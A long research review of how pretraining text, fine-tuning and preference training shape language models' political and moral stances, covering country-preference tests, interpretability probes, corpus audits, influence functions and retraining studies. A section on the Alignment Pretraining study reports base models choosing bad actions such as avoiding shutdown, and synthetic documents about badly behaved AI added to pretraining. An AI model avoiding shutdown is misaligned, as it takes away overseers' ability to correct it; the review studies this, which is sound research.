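The test consists of 79 short stories about a conflict between two unnamed countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. The first country claims a navigation error, and the second calls the incursion deliberate. Bladon and Bent filled in the names with all 28 pairs of eight countries, then asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They recorded the log-odds between the answer letters A and B and averaged them over both orders of the countries. If a model really favors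 China, it should answer the first question with China and the second with the other country. The main results use the 31 stories where the answers usually flipped this way.

The clearest change was in Qwen. In English, its base model scored −0.15 log-odds on favouring China, which is not statistically different from zero, and its tuned version scored +2.91. This shift of 3.06 multiplies the odds by about 21. The paper's abstract reports an 18-fold shift in odds, but 18 is roughly e^2.91, the odds that the tuned model reached.

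No other Chinese model came close to this.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Shift | Tuned, after a short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | −2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | −0.38 |

For the last column, the researchers let the tuned models write one or two sentences of reasoning, then measured the log-odds at the final answer. Qwen still favoured China, but at odds of about 2.3 to 1 instead of 18 to 1. The other three models leaned the other way.

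The three Western models moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04 log-odds, and three Chinese models moved towards it. In the paper's main count, then, six of seven developers' models shifted in the direction associated with the developer's region. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight. A second test, which also uses the size of the shifts, gave a p-value of 0.032, but Qwen alone accounts for more than a third of the total shift.

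The count also depends on some debatable decisions. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's "base" model had already seen instruction data, so they exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral. They still count its shift as one of the six, however. Without it the result is five of six, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22 percent of the time. Yi's direction depends on the scoring. Its tuned version tends to open its answer with a bracket, and before the researchers corrected for this, Yi seemed to have moved towards China as well.

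A Western model counts as siding with its developer if it moves against China, however its view of the developer's own country changes. Mistral is French, but its tuned version scored −1.46 on favouring France when prompted in English. It favoured France only when prompted in French, scoring +0.45. Five of the seven tuned models were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English, but the increase was not reliably larger than in the base models.

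The Western results could also be explained by post-training only making existing leanings more extreme, as the near-certain answers of text-davinci-003 suggest it can. The six base models that Bladon and Bent call near-neutral all scored slightly below zero, between −0.73 and −0.15. Amplifying those leanings would have moved all three Western models against China, and all three shifts would have been counted as due to their developers' region. Amplification can't explain Qwen, which went from slightly below zero to far above it.

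Wording is also unlikely to explain Qwen's result. The preference persisted across three rephrasings of the question, and an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the score from 3.09 to 1.37 but didn't eliminate the preference. Giving the base and tuned models identical prompts changed the gap between them by at most about 0.3. With invented country names, the tuned Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, so the preference doesn't require facts about real countries.

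### Whether "the humans" are responsible

The paper's title names a source, but comparing a base model with its tuned version identifies only the stage of training at which the values changed. Tuning can use other models' answers and verdicts as well as people's. Qwen's developer might also have given annotators a written policy on how to discuss national sovereignty, in which case the annotators' labels would reflect that policy rather than their own views. The contrast with "the data" is also misleading, because example answers and preference pairs are data.

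Bladon and Bent write that they cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and safety training, because the developers disclose too little. They also cannot tell a deliberate goal from a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness. As a next step, they suggest testing models saved between training stages.

"Not the data" could also be wrong if the pretraining text gave the base model a leaning that the test failed to detect. Christian and colleagues found that base models from different developers already differ in how they favour words about agency (such as achievement) and communion (such as care). The claim that post-training created the preference relies on the assumption that the base model had no preference because it scored near zero.

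### When a base model only looks neutral

A base model can score zero because it has no preference between the countries or because it fails to process the task correctly. Suppose it favours the letter A by 1.2 log-odds, whichever country A stands for. The score then favours China by 1.2 when China is A and the opponent by 1.2 when China is B, so the average is zero. Averaging over both orders removes the preference for a letter, but it also makes a model that ignores the story look fair.

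Bladon and Bent checked how much probability each model gave to the two letters. The Mistral base model gave them only 0.04 percent in English, so its log-odds compare two answers it would almost never give. The Qwen base model gave them 99.8 percent, which shows that it would answer in the right format, but not that it followed the story. Checking whether the base model blames the attacking country more often than the country under attack would help test this. If it does, its even-handedness between China and other countries is more convincing.

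Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, taught the format within the prompt. They used a questionnaire that 192 elected members of the Swiss parliament had filled in as candidates. For each member, they gave the model 60 questions with that member's yes-or-no answers and had it predict the answer to one more, repeating this for seven target statements. The bias score is the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of members who said yes. Averaging over real politicians with different views keeps the examples from pushing the model towards one side.

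Without the examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens. Adding the examples let the researchers compare base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and OLMo 7B. Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most statements but reversed the direction of bias on a few. On the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score went from 21 points too much agreement to 26.5 points too little.

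This may not be a reversal of opinion, because the base model had almost no leaning either way. About 30 percent of the members agreed with the statement, so a bias of +21 means that the base model gave "yes" a probability of about 51 percent, and −26.5 means that the tuned model gave it about 3 percent. Even with 60 examples, the two models were not equally good at the task. Across all seven statements, the base model predicted individual members' answers correctly 54.5 percent of the time and the tuned model 83.9 percent. Always choosing the more common answer would have been correct 61.6 percent of the time.

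OLMo fails more obviously. Its base model answered "no" in all 1,222 cases, which produces a large bias score on most of the statements but isn't evidence of a political leaning. The examples in the prompt also seem to work mainly by teaching the format. When Haller and colleagues replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, the scores remained about as stable under rewording, though some changed direction. The last example had an especially strong influence.

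Another remedy is to look for what the base model has learned without giving it any correct answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." The algorithm starts with random true-or-false labels for a few claims, then proposes further labels and revisions. It favours sets of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and it penalises contradictions.

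The researchers tested four base models on 2,024 claims from a collection of everyday moral judgements. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing. With the algorithm, all four models matched the human labels at least 81 percent of the time, better than the chat versions did when asked directly. The gains were smaller where the task required weighing consequences. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 52 to 60 percent on judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant, but from 65 to 86 percent on everyday wrongs.

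Base models can therefore contain moral distinctions that direct questions don't reveal, which makes a score near zero less reassuring. But Alizadeh and colleagues measured agreement with human labels on questions where most people agree. On political questions, consistently left-wing answers and consistently right-wing answers could both be coherent, and the algorithm would not necessarily find the stance that the model takes by default.

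### A partisan direction inside Llama 3.1

Examining a model's internal activity avoids some of the trouble with answer formats. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B this way. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers. In earlier work on the tuned model, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction among these numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Projecting the model's internal state onto this direction gives a partisan score, which is positive on the Republican side.

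Tam then gave both versions 84 openings to complete, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the tuned model's only from −0.01 to 0.39. The text changed similarly. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", the base model continued in the foundation's voice, while the tuned model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The base model took different sides on different issues, calling abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster.

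Almost all of the tuned model's scores were on the Republican side, yet its answers were balanced. Tam traced most of this offset to the congressional tweets used in the analysis. Another part came from a feature associated with numbered lists and formal citations, a style more common in the Republican tweets. So a model's position on a partisan scale can reflect format rather than opinion, even when it is measured inside the model.

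To find out what happened to the political content, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of recurring patterns, called features. Five features corresponded to recognisable partisan themes, such as attacks on President Biden. Some of these were active in the base model on some prompts, but none was active in the tuned model on any of the 84 prompts. Tam then added two of the features to the models' internal states while the models were writing. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the tuned model still described them neutrally.

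Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output. The evidence supports a weaker claim. The partisan direction came from the tuned model, and Tam cautions that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan positions. Both models' scores moved equally when Tam added a feature, but adding the same vector guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence about the models. In the earlier work, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction did produce partisan text, so the connection seems to have been weakened, or limited to certain directions, rather than cut.

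Tam notes that Llama 3.1 went through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and DPO, with no reinforcement learning. The change therefore can't be credited to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training on a reward model with an algorithm such as PPO. The comparison can't show which of these methods made the model neutral. If the example answers were already balanced, the model could have become neutral just by imitating them.

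Tam's tuned model became more even-handed, while most of Bladon and Bent's tuned models developed stronger preferences between countries. These results are compatible because Tam let the model write freely, so it could present both sides, while Bladon and Bent made theirs pick one. Tam suggests that the left lean in many earlier studies may also come from forcing a choice.

### Adding a known political leaning

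Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, also compare models before and after training, but they start with models that developers have already tuned to follow instructions. They call these models "unaligned" and the same models after additional political training "aligned". Their study therefore can't show what ordinary post-training does to a base model. Its advantage is that the researchers knew exactly what training they had added.

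They first tested 15 tuned models on 239 statements from European voting advice tools, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models gave answers stable enough to analyse. These mostly leaned left, with few differences between languages, although answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more supportive of environmental protection than answers in English.

The researchers then trained Phi 3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on statements from English-language party manifestos. They used a left-wing and a right-wing dataset, each with 20,000 examples that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In the left-wing dataset, the preferred answer was the one a left-wing position implies, and in the right-wing dataset it was the opposite answer. Both models moved in the intended direction on most issues. They had started on the left, and they moved further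 to the right than to the left.

The shift appeared in all five languages, even though all the training data was in English. A left-wing answer in Italian is therefore weak evidence that Italian text or Italian raters caused it. The result may not extend to all languages or topics, because Mistral's attitude to France in Bladon and Bent's test changed sharply between English and French.

Weeber and colleagues also asked the models for opinionated summaries of political issues and used a larger Llama model to evaluate them. The left-trained versions wrote the most left-leaning text and the right-trained versions the least, but almost all of them still leaned left. Tam's explanation of the left lean is therefore incomplete, because these models were not choosing between fixed answers, although the prompt did ask them to take a position. The remaining lean also shows that preference training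 on short agree-or-disagree answers can fall well short of changing what a model writes at length. The two versions of each model started from the same weights and learned from opposite labels, so the difference between them can be attributed to the labels. Comparing released base and tuned models can't isolate a cause in this way.

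## Looking for a model's opinions in its pretraining text

If a base model already has a stance, its pretraining text is the most likely source. Researchers can examine that text only if the developer has published the full corpus. The simplest approach is to count the opinions in the corpus and compare them with the model's. Training-data attribution estimates how much each document affected a particular answer. The strongest evidence comes from changing the text, retraining the model and testing whether its value profile changes.

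### Auditing a corpus

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, audited the corpora behind several open models. The first version of the study, from September 2025, covered OLMo 2. The revised version covers Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, which the researchers chose because their training corpora don't overlap. They randomly sampled each corpus, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

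| Corpus | Model trained on it | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 7B | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | Olmo 3 7B | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 11B | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |

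Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, but both are rare. The exact figures depend on the classifier. In a test on 2,923 US news articles, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left to right may be higher. The reported precision and recall also imply that it mislabelled as left-leaning about 8 percent of the articles that weren't. That error rate exceeds the share of Dolma 3 documents it labelled left-leaning. A typical web page is probably easier to recognise as neutral than a news article, but the test doesn't show how many of the "left-leaning" web pages are mislabelled. Sorting news articles by the known leaning of their outlets, which needs no classifier, also gave more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

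To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. A corpus's score for a policy is the number of supporting documents minus opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. In the first version of the study, 3 percent of the political documents from Dolma supported a restrictive migration policy and 7 percent opposed it, which gives (3 − 7) / (3 + 7), or −0.4. They scored the models on the same scale, from −1 to 1, by asking them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice tools. They used 72 versions of each statement and prompt, and sampled 30 answers to each version.

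The last column of the table gives the Pearson correlation between a corpus's eight scores and the model's eight. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. All the correlations are statistically significant except the one for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers.

### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation means a model gives most support to the policies its training text supports most. The model can still be much more one-sided than the text. If a corpus scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three policies and the model scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is exactly 1. The correlation estimates are also imprecise because they use only eight policies. The 95 percent confidence interval for Falcon 2 is 0.46 to 0.98.

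A bigger problem is that the corpora resemble each other. Their policy scores have an average correlation of 0.96. If that figure holds for RefinedWeb and Dolma 3, then the stances of Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, must have a correlation of at least 0.71 with Dolma 3. A model's stances can therefore match a corpus it wasn't trained on.

The datasets used at different stages of training also resemble each other. In the first version of the study, the finished OLMo 2 13B correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with its two pretraining corpora, 0.95 with its fine-tuning data and 0.93 with its preference data. Ceron and colleagues suggest that the model already matches its data after pretraining, because the correlation for Olmo 3 rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 with supervised fine-tuning. But Olmo 3's base model has already learned from some assistant-style text. The researchers describe their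 correlations as associative rather than causal.

A model might also resemble its corpus because both resemble public opinion. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared eight models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those of survey respondents and those in training text. The cases covered subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control, and an earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each ruling. For example, 54 percent of respondents agreed that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic; agreement was 77 percent among Republicans and 29 percent among Democrats.

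Xu and colleagues asked each model about each case 30 times. They then searched five open corpora for keywords from the case and had Llama 3 70B rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each document supported the ruling. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's.

Two versions of OLMo 7B were the only models whose exact pretraining corpus, Dolma, was in the study. Across the 32 cases, their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, significantly more than with the survey groups. The other results were less clear. Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Llama 3 70B had also rated the documents, so the way it interprets the issues could have affected both its answers and the ratings they were compared with.

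GPT-4o also matched Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus, OSCAR, better than it matched the survey groups, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. This match may reflect text that all large web corpora share, or later training that pushed the model in the same direction.

The survey respondents were members of the public, not the people who rated the models' answers. A model that disagrees with the public could still have learned its stances from raters or a judge. The researchers compared OLMo with its post-training data and found no significant correlation, but only 15 of the 32 cases appeared in the fine-tuning data and 10 in the preference data, which is too few to show that post-training had no effect.

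### Tracing an answer to individual documents

A corpus audit treats all documents as equally important. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate how a model would change if one training document counted for more or less. For a stance, we can measure the change in the log-odds between two fixed answers, such as "Yes" and "No" to "Should immigration be reduced?":

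change in log-odds ≈ −ε × g_stance · H⁻¹ · g_doc.

The first factor, ε, is the extra weight given to the document. The other factors describe how the model responds:

- g_doc is the gradient of the document's loss. The loss is higher when the model gives the document's text a lower probability, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly the gradient of the average loss over all the training text changes as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated change large in directions where the rest of the training text does little to hold the parameters in place.
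- g_stance lists how fast the log-odds rise as each parameter increases.

The derivation of the formula starts at the end of training, when the average loss is at a minimum and its gradient is therefore zero. Giving a document extra weight ε adds ε × g_doc to the gradient. Shifting the parameters by Δ adds H × Δ, and they settle where the two terms cancel, so H × Δ + ε × g_doc = 0. Solving for Δ gives −ε × H⁻¹ × g_doc, and multiplying by g_stance converts this shift in parameters into a shift in log-odds.

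Suppose a model has one parameter and 1,000 training documents. For one document, g_doc is −3, so raising the parameter makes that document more probable. If H is 4 and g_stance is 2, the change in log-odds is −ε × 2 × (1/4) × (−3), or 1.5ε. Removing the document means setting ε to −1/1,000, which lowers the log-odds of "Yes" by 0.0015.

The formula approximates the effect of retraining the model with the document's weight changed. It assumes that training reached a minimum and that the change is small, but developers of large language models usually stop before that point, and removing thousands of similar documents is not a small change. Computing H is also impractical, because H has 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers therefore use approximations and related methods.

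Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, applied two such methods to text about animal welfare. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that includes one of the researchers, had made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles about companies, politicians and other subjects. The researchers examined whether these edits affected how models handle questions such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?"

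The first method, TrackStar, compares the gradient for a question with the gradients for a set of documents. The researchers gave it 36 sections from the edits and 36 other sections from the same articles, so by chance half of the highest-ranked sections would come from the edits. With Llama 3.1 8B, the edits made up 68 percent of the five highest-ranked sections for animal welfare questions and 52 percent for other questions about the same organisations and people.

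The second method, MAGIC, follows a document's effect through every step of a training run and estimates how the model's loss on a question would change without that document. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 sections from the edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, repeating the run with five random seeds. In every run, the ten most influential documents for animal welfare questions were all edits. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten were edits.

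These results show that text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text on the same topic. Neither method measured opinions, so the results don't show that the edits changed the model's opinion of factory farming. The study also lacked a comparison with animal welfare text by other writers, so the topic could explain the result as well as the advocates' framing could. MAGIC measured influence within a set of 236 documents, half of them edits, whereas the same edits would be a tiny part of a corpus with trillions of tokens.

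As a check, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model only on the edits and another only on the random passages. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.4 on the animal welfare text for the first copy and 12.4 for the second. The abstract calls this text "held-out", but according to the methods section, both copies were tested on the two sets of text used for training. If so, the first copy's lower perplexity may be partly due to memorisation.

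The documents that most affect a model's predictions may also differ from those that most affect its values. Brazilek and colleagues found that the most influential edits contained specific, dated commitments, such as a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) instead measured how training on different texts changed a model's reasoning about animal welfare. Moralised and evaluative wording had a stronger effect than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios.

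Researchers can test an attribution method by adding training examples that change the model in a known way, then checking whether the method ranks those examples highest. *f-INE* (2025) adds 50 biased examples about a public figure such as Joe Biden to a clean instruction dataset, which makes the tuned model more negative about that person. Without a test like this, the conclusion can depend on the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the method that supports a desired claim about influence and ignore negative results from other methods.

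### Changing the text and training again

Retraining avoids these approximations. An early example is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), who continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models generally shifted toward the text's political leaning, though mostly by small amounts, and the differences carried over to tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. Xu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that post-training changes opinions only slightly, but it can't show that, because it tested continued pretraining and did not turn the models into assistants.

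A later paper, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), reports that continued pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Some developers already remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes filtering Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. To measure the effect of such a filter, a developer would have to train a second model without it.

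Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran an experiment of this kind, although it concerned the conduct of AI systems rather than politics. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which affected about 9 percent of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

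The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had written synthetic documents about similar situations, with an average of more than 2,700 of each kind per scenario. They kept the other 1,503 scenarios out of the synthetic text. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with related documents | Scenarios without |
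|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, based on the recipe for Olmo 3. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 percent of the time on the first set of scenarios, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The identical post-training can't explain this difference by itself. The synthetic text also worked when the researchers added it only in the last 1 percent of base model training. In one comparison after post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had received such text throughout.

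The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI had the worst score before post-training but scored better afterwards than the model trained on ordinary text. A leaning in a base model therefore does not reliably predict the direction of its effect on the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

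The researchers did only one run for each type of text because each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Their post-training data dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the behaviour being tested. The effect of pretraining may have persisted partly because little of the post-training data counteracted it.

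*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later data does oppose it. Midtraining is extra training on selected documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers trained separate copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on each set, with 190 million tokens of midtraining.

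Both copies then received general instruction tuning and 8,192 examples of the job in which the charter and profit pointed to the same choice, so the examples taught the task without favouring either motive. In test cases where the motives conflicted, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose profit 92 percent of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained copy then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose profit only 46 percent of the time. But in conversation, the charter-trained copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A researcher who only asked this copy about its values would have attributed the charter motive to the midtraining documents without noticing that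 it no longer controlled most of the copy's choices.

The type of post-training mattered too. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percent after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 percent after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. The task was artificial, and a few examples may have less effect on political views that appear throughout a pretraining corpus. But the result shows that a small share of post-training data can outweigh a much larger amount of earlier text, even in a fairly large model.

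### What would count against a pretraining explanation

Suppose a finished assistant supports immigration, and so does most of the political text in its pretraining corpus. If pretraining caused the stance, a model pretrained on text with a different balance of opinions should give different answers after the same post-training. If both models ended up with the same profile, the difference in text would not have affected the finished assistant, even if it had affected the base models. Ceron and colleagues leave this kind of test to future work.

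A mismatch between a corpus and its model is weaker evidence. In the revised audit by Ceron and colleagues, Pythia's answers slightly favour restrictive migration policy, while the documents in its corpus mostly oppose it. The balance of documents may not determine the model's stance, but Pythia's many invalid answers make its score unreliable, and a few documents repeated often in training might influence the model more than many that appeared once.

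Qwen's base model showed no measurable stance in Bladon and Bent's test of attitudes to China. Such a result also counts against pretraining as the source, but the stance might be latent. A researcher could check by borrowing the idea of ambiguous examples from Baines and colleagues and fine-tuning the base model on questions and answers that teach the format but never touch on China or international conflict. If a preference for China then appeared, pretraining would be its likely source. If it appeared only after training on the developer's own examples or preference data, that data would be a better explanation.

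## Following a model's stances through fine-tuning and preference training

Comparing a base model with its finished version can show that post-training changed a stance, but not which stage changed it. Researchers who run the post-training themselves can save copies of the model along the way and test each one. Bhatia and colleagues did this with four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They fine-tuned each model on example answers, then trained it on preference pairs, and gave the saved copies their free-answer test of 550 questions on 11 topics.

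The researchers used GPT-4o to label the answers. To check how much the results depended on it, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 of the same answers, and the two models agreed on 93 percent. The labels are less clear for questions about race, where GPT-4o had to decide whether an answer supports "racism". An answer that calls racism a serious problem might count as support.

### Drift magnitude and drift time

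Drift magnitude is the change in a topic's average support, neutral or oppose probability between two saved copies of a model. If the support probability for immigration is 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.45 afterwards, its drift magnitude is +0.15. The three magnitudes for a topic add up to zero, apart from rounding, so when support rises, the neutral probability, the oppose probability or both must fall.

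Drift time measures how early in a training stage the change happens. It is the fraction of the stage's training steps taken before the probability first comes within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value in that stage. For example, if support rises to a peak of 0.46, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.50, and first reaches 0.42 after 200 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.2. A stance that barely moves may start inside the interval, so a low drift time is informative only if the magnitude is large.

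### What the example answers do

The researchers used two datasets for supervised fine-tuning. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and the English part supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 tasks with answers, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 examples written by people. The table shows how each dataset changed the models' stances on immigration.

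| Model | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.12 | +0.36 | −0.24 | +0.13 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.22 | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −0.20 | +0.31 | −0.11 | +0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

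Training on WildChat made all four models more neutral on all 11 topics. The effect was largest for the larger Llama on abortion, where its neutral share rose by 0.76. Training on Alpaca moved both Llama models towards supporting immigration but had little effect on the smaller Qwen.

The shift towards neutrality was also fast. Its drift time was 0.09 for every model and topic, which is when the researchers saved their first copy, so the shift may have been faster still. The stances then levelled off while the learning rate (the size of each training step) was still near its peak. On the researchers' schedule, it is still almost 90 percent of its peak a quarter of the way through training.

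To compare the models with their training data, the researchers picked the examples most similar to the test questions and had GPT-4o label them too. In the first version of the paper, 62.8 percent of the WildChat examples were neutral and 61.9 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The revised version gives 72.3 and 67 percent. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals, so a "neutral" model may have learned to decline such questions rather than to weigh both sides. When asked whether abortion should be legal and free in all circumstances, the smaller Llama fine-tuned on WildChat said that it had no personal opinions but then summarised the arguments on each side.

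The match between data and models suggests that the models learned stances from the examples, but doesn't prove it, because WildChat also has more than five times as many examples as Alpaca, different prompts and a different author. A stricter test would keep WildChat's prompts and change only the stances in the replies.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two common preference datasets of about 61,000 pairs each, using PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO). GPT-4 had scored the answers in the first dataset, UltraFeedback. Human raters had compared the answers in the second, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, for helpfulness and harmlessness. SimPO learns from stored pairs, as DPO does, but without a reference model. It trains the policy to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by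 a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on such data causes "minimal to no value drift". Their results for the smaller Llama don't fully support this. When they trained its WildChat version on UltraFeedback, support for abortion rose by only 0.05 under PPO, but support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Fine-tuning on WildChat had lowered support for climate action by only 0.03, so preference training changed it far more. Fine-tuning had also raised the neutral share on climate by 0.25, and SimPO then lowered it by 0.24, almost to the base model's level.

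The researchers attribute the small changes to a small value gap between the preferred and rejected answers. They represent each answer by its three stance probabilities and measure the gap as the Euclidean distance between the two answers. For example, answers with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) are √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, apart. An answer that fully supports a topic is 1.41 away from one that fully opposes it. In both datasets, most pairs had distances close to zero, so the labels rarely favored one stance over another.

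But a distance doesn't show which stance a pair favours. Small gaps can add up if nearly all the pairs favour supportive answers, but they may cancel out if half slightly favour supportive answers and half slightly favour opposing ones. UltraFeedback lowered the neutral share on abortion, immigration and climate under all three algorithms, which suggests that some of its gaps point the same way, possibly because GPT-4 scored answers for following instructions and being helpful, and an answer that declines to give an opinion may do badly on both. Averaging the signed differences in stance would test whether the gaps share a direction.

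### Reversing the labels

To see what a large value gap does, the researchers built a synthetic dataset. They took 9,453 UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF prompts related to the 11 topics and had Qwen 2.5 72B write one answer in favour of a stance and one against it. They then trained models under two conditions. In the support condition, the supportive answer was labelled as preferred in every pair, and in the oppose condition the labels were swapped. Both conditions used the same prompts and answers, so any difference between the resulting models comes from the labels or from chance.

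DPO had the largest effects on models fine-tuned on WildChat. The table shows how much support increased in the support condition and how much opposition increased in the oppose condition.

| Topic | Llama 3 3B: support | Llama 3 3B: opposition | Qwen 3 4B: support | Qwen 3 4B: opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
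| Progressive economic policy | +0.77 | +0.63 | +0.75 | +0.23 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
| Elections and politics | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.52 | +0.16 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already holds but only partly installs opposing ones. This describes Qwen well, since support rose more than opposition on nine of the 11 topics, and one of the two exceptions was the death penalty, which the base model often opposed. It describes Llama less well. Llama was at least 86 percent neutral on abortion before DPO, so opposition was at most 14 percent, but it rose to 90 percent or more.

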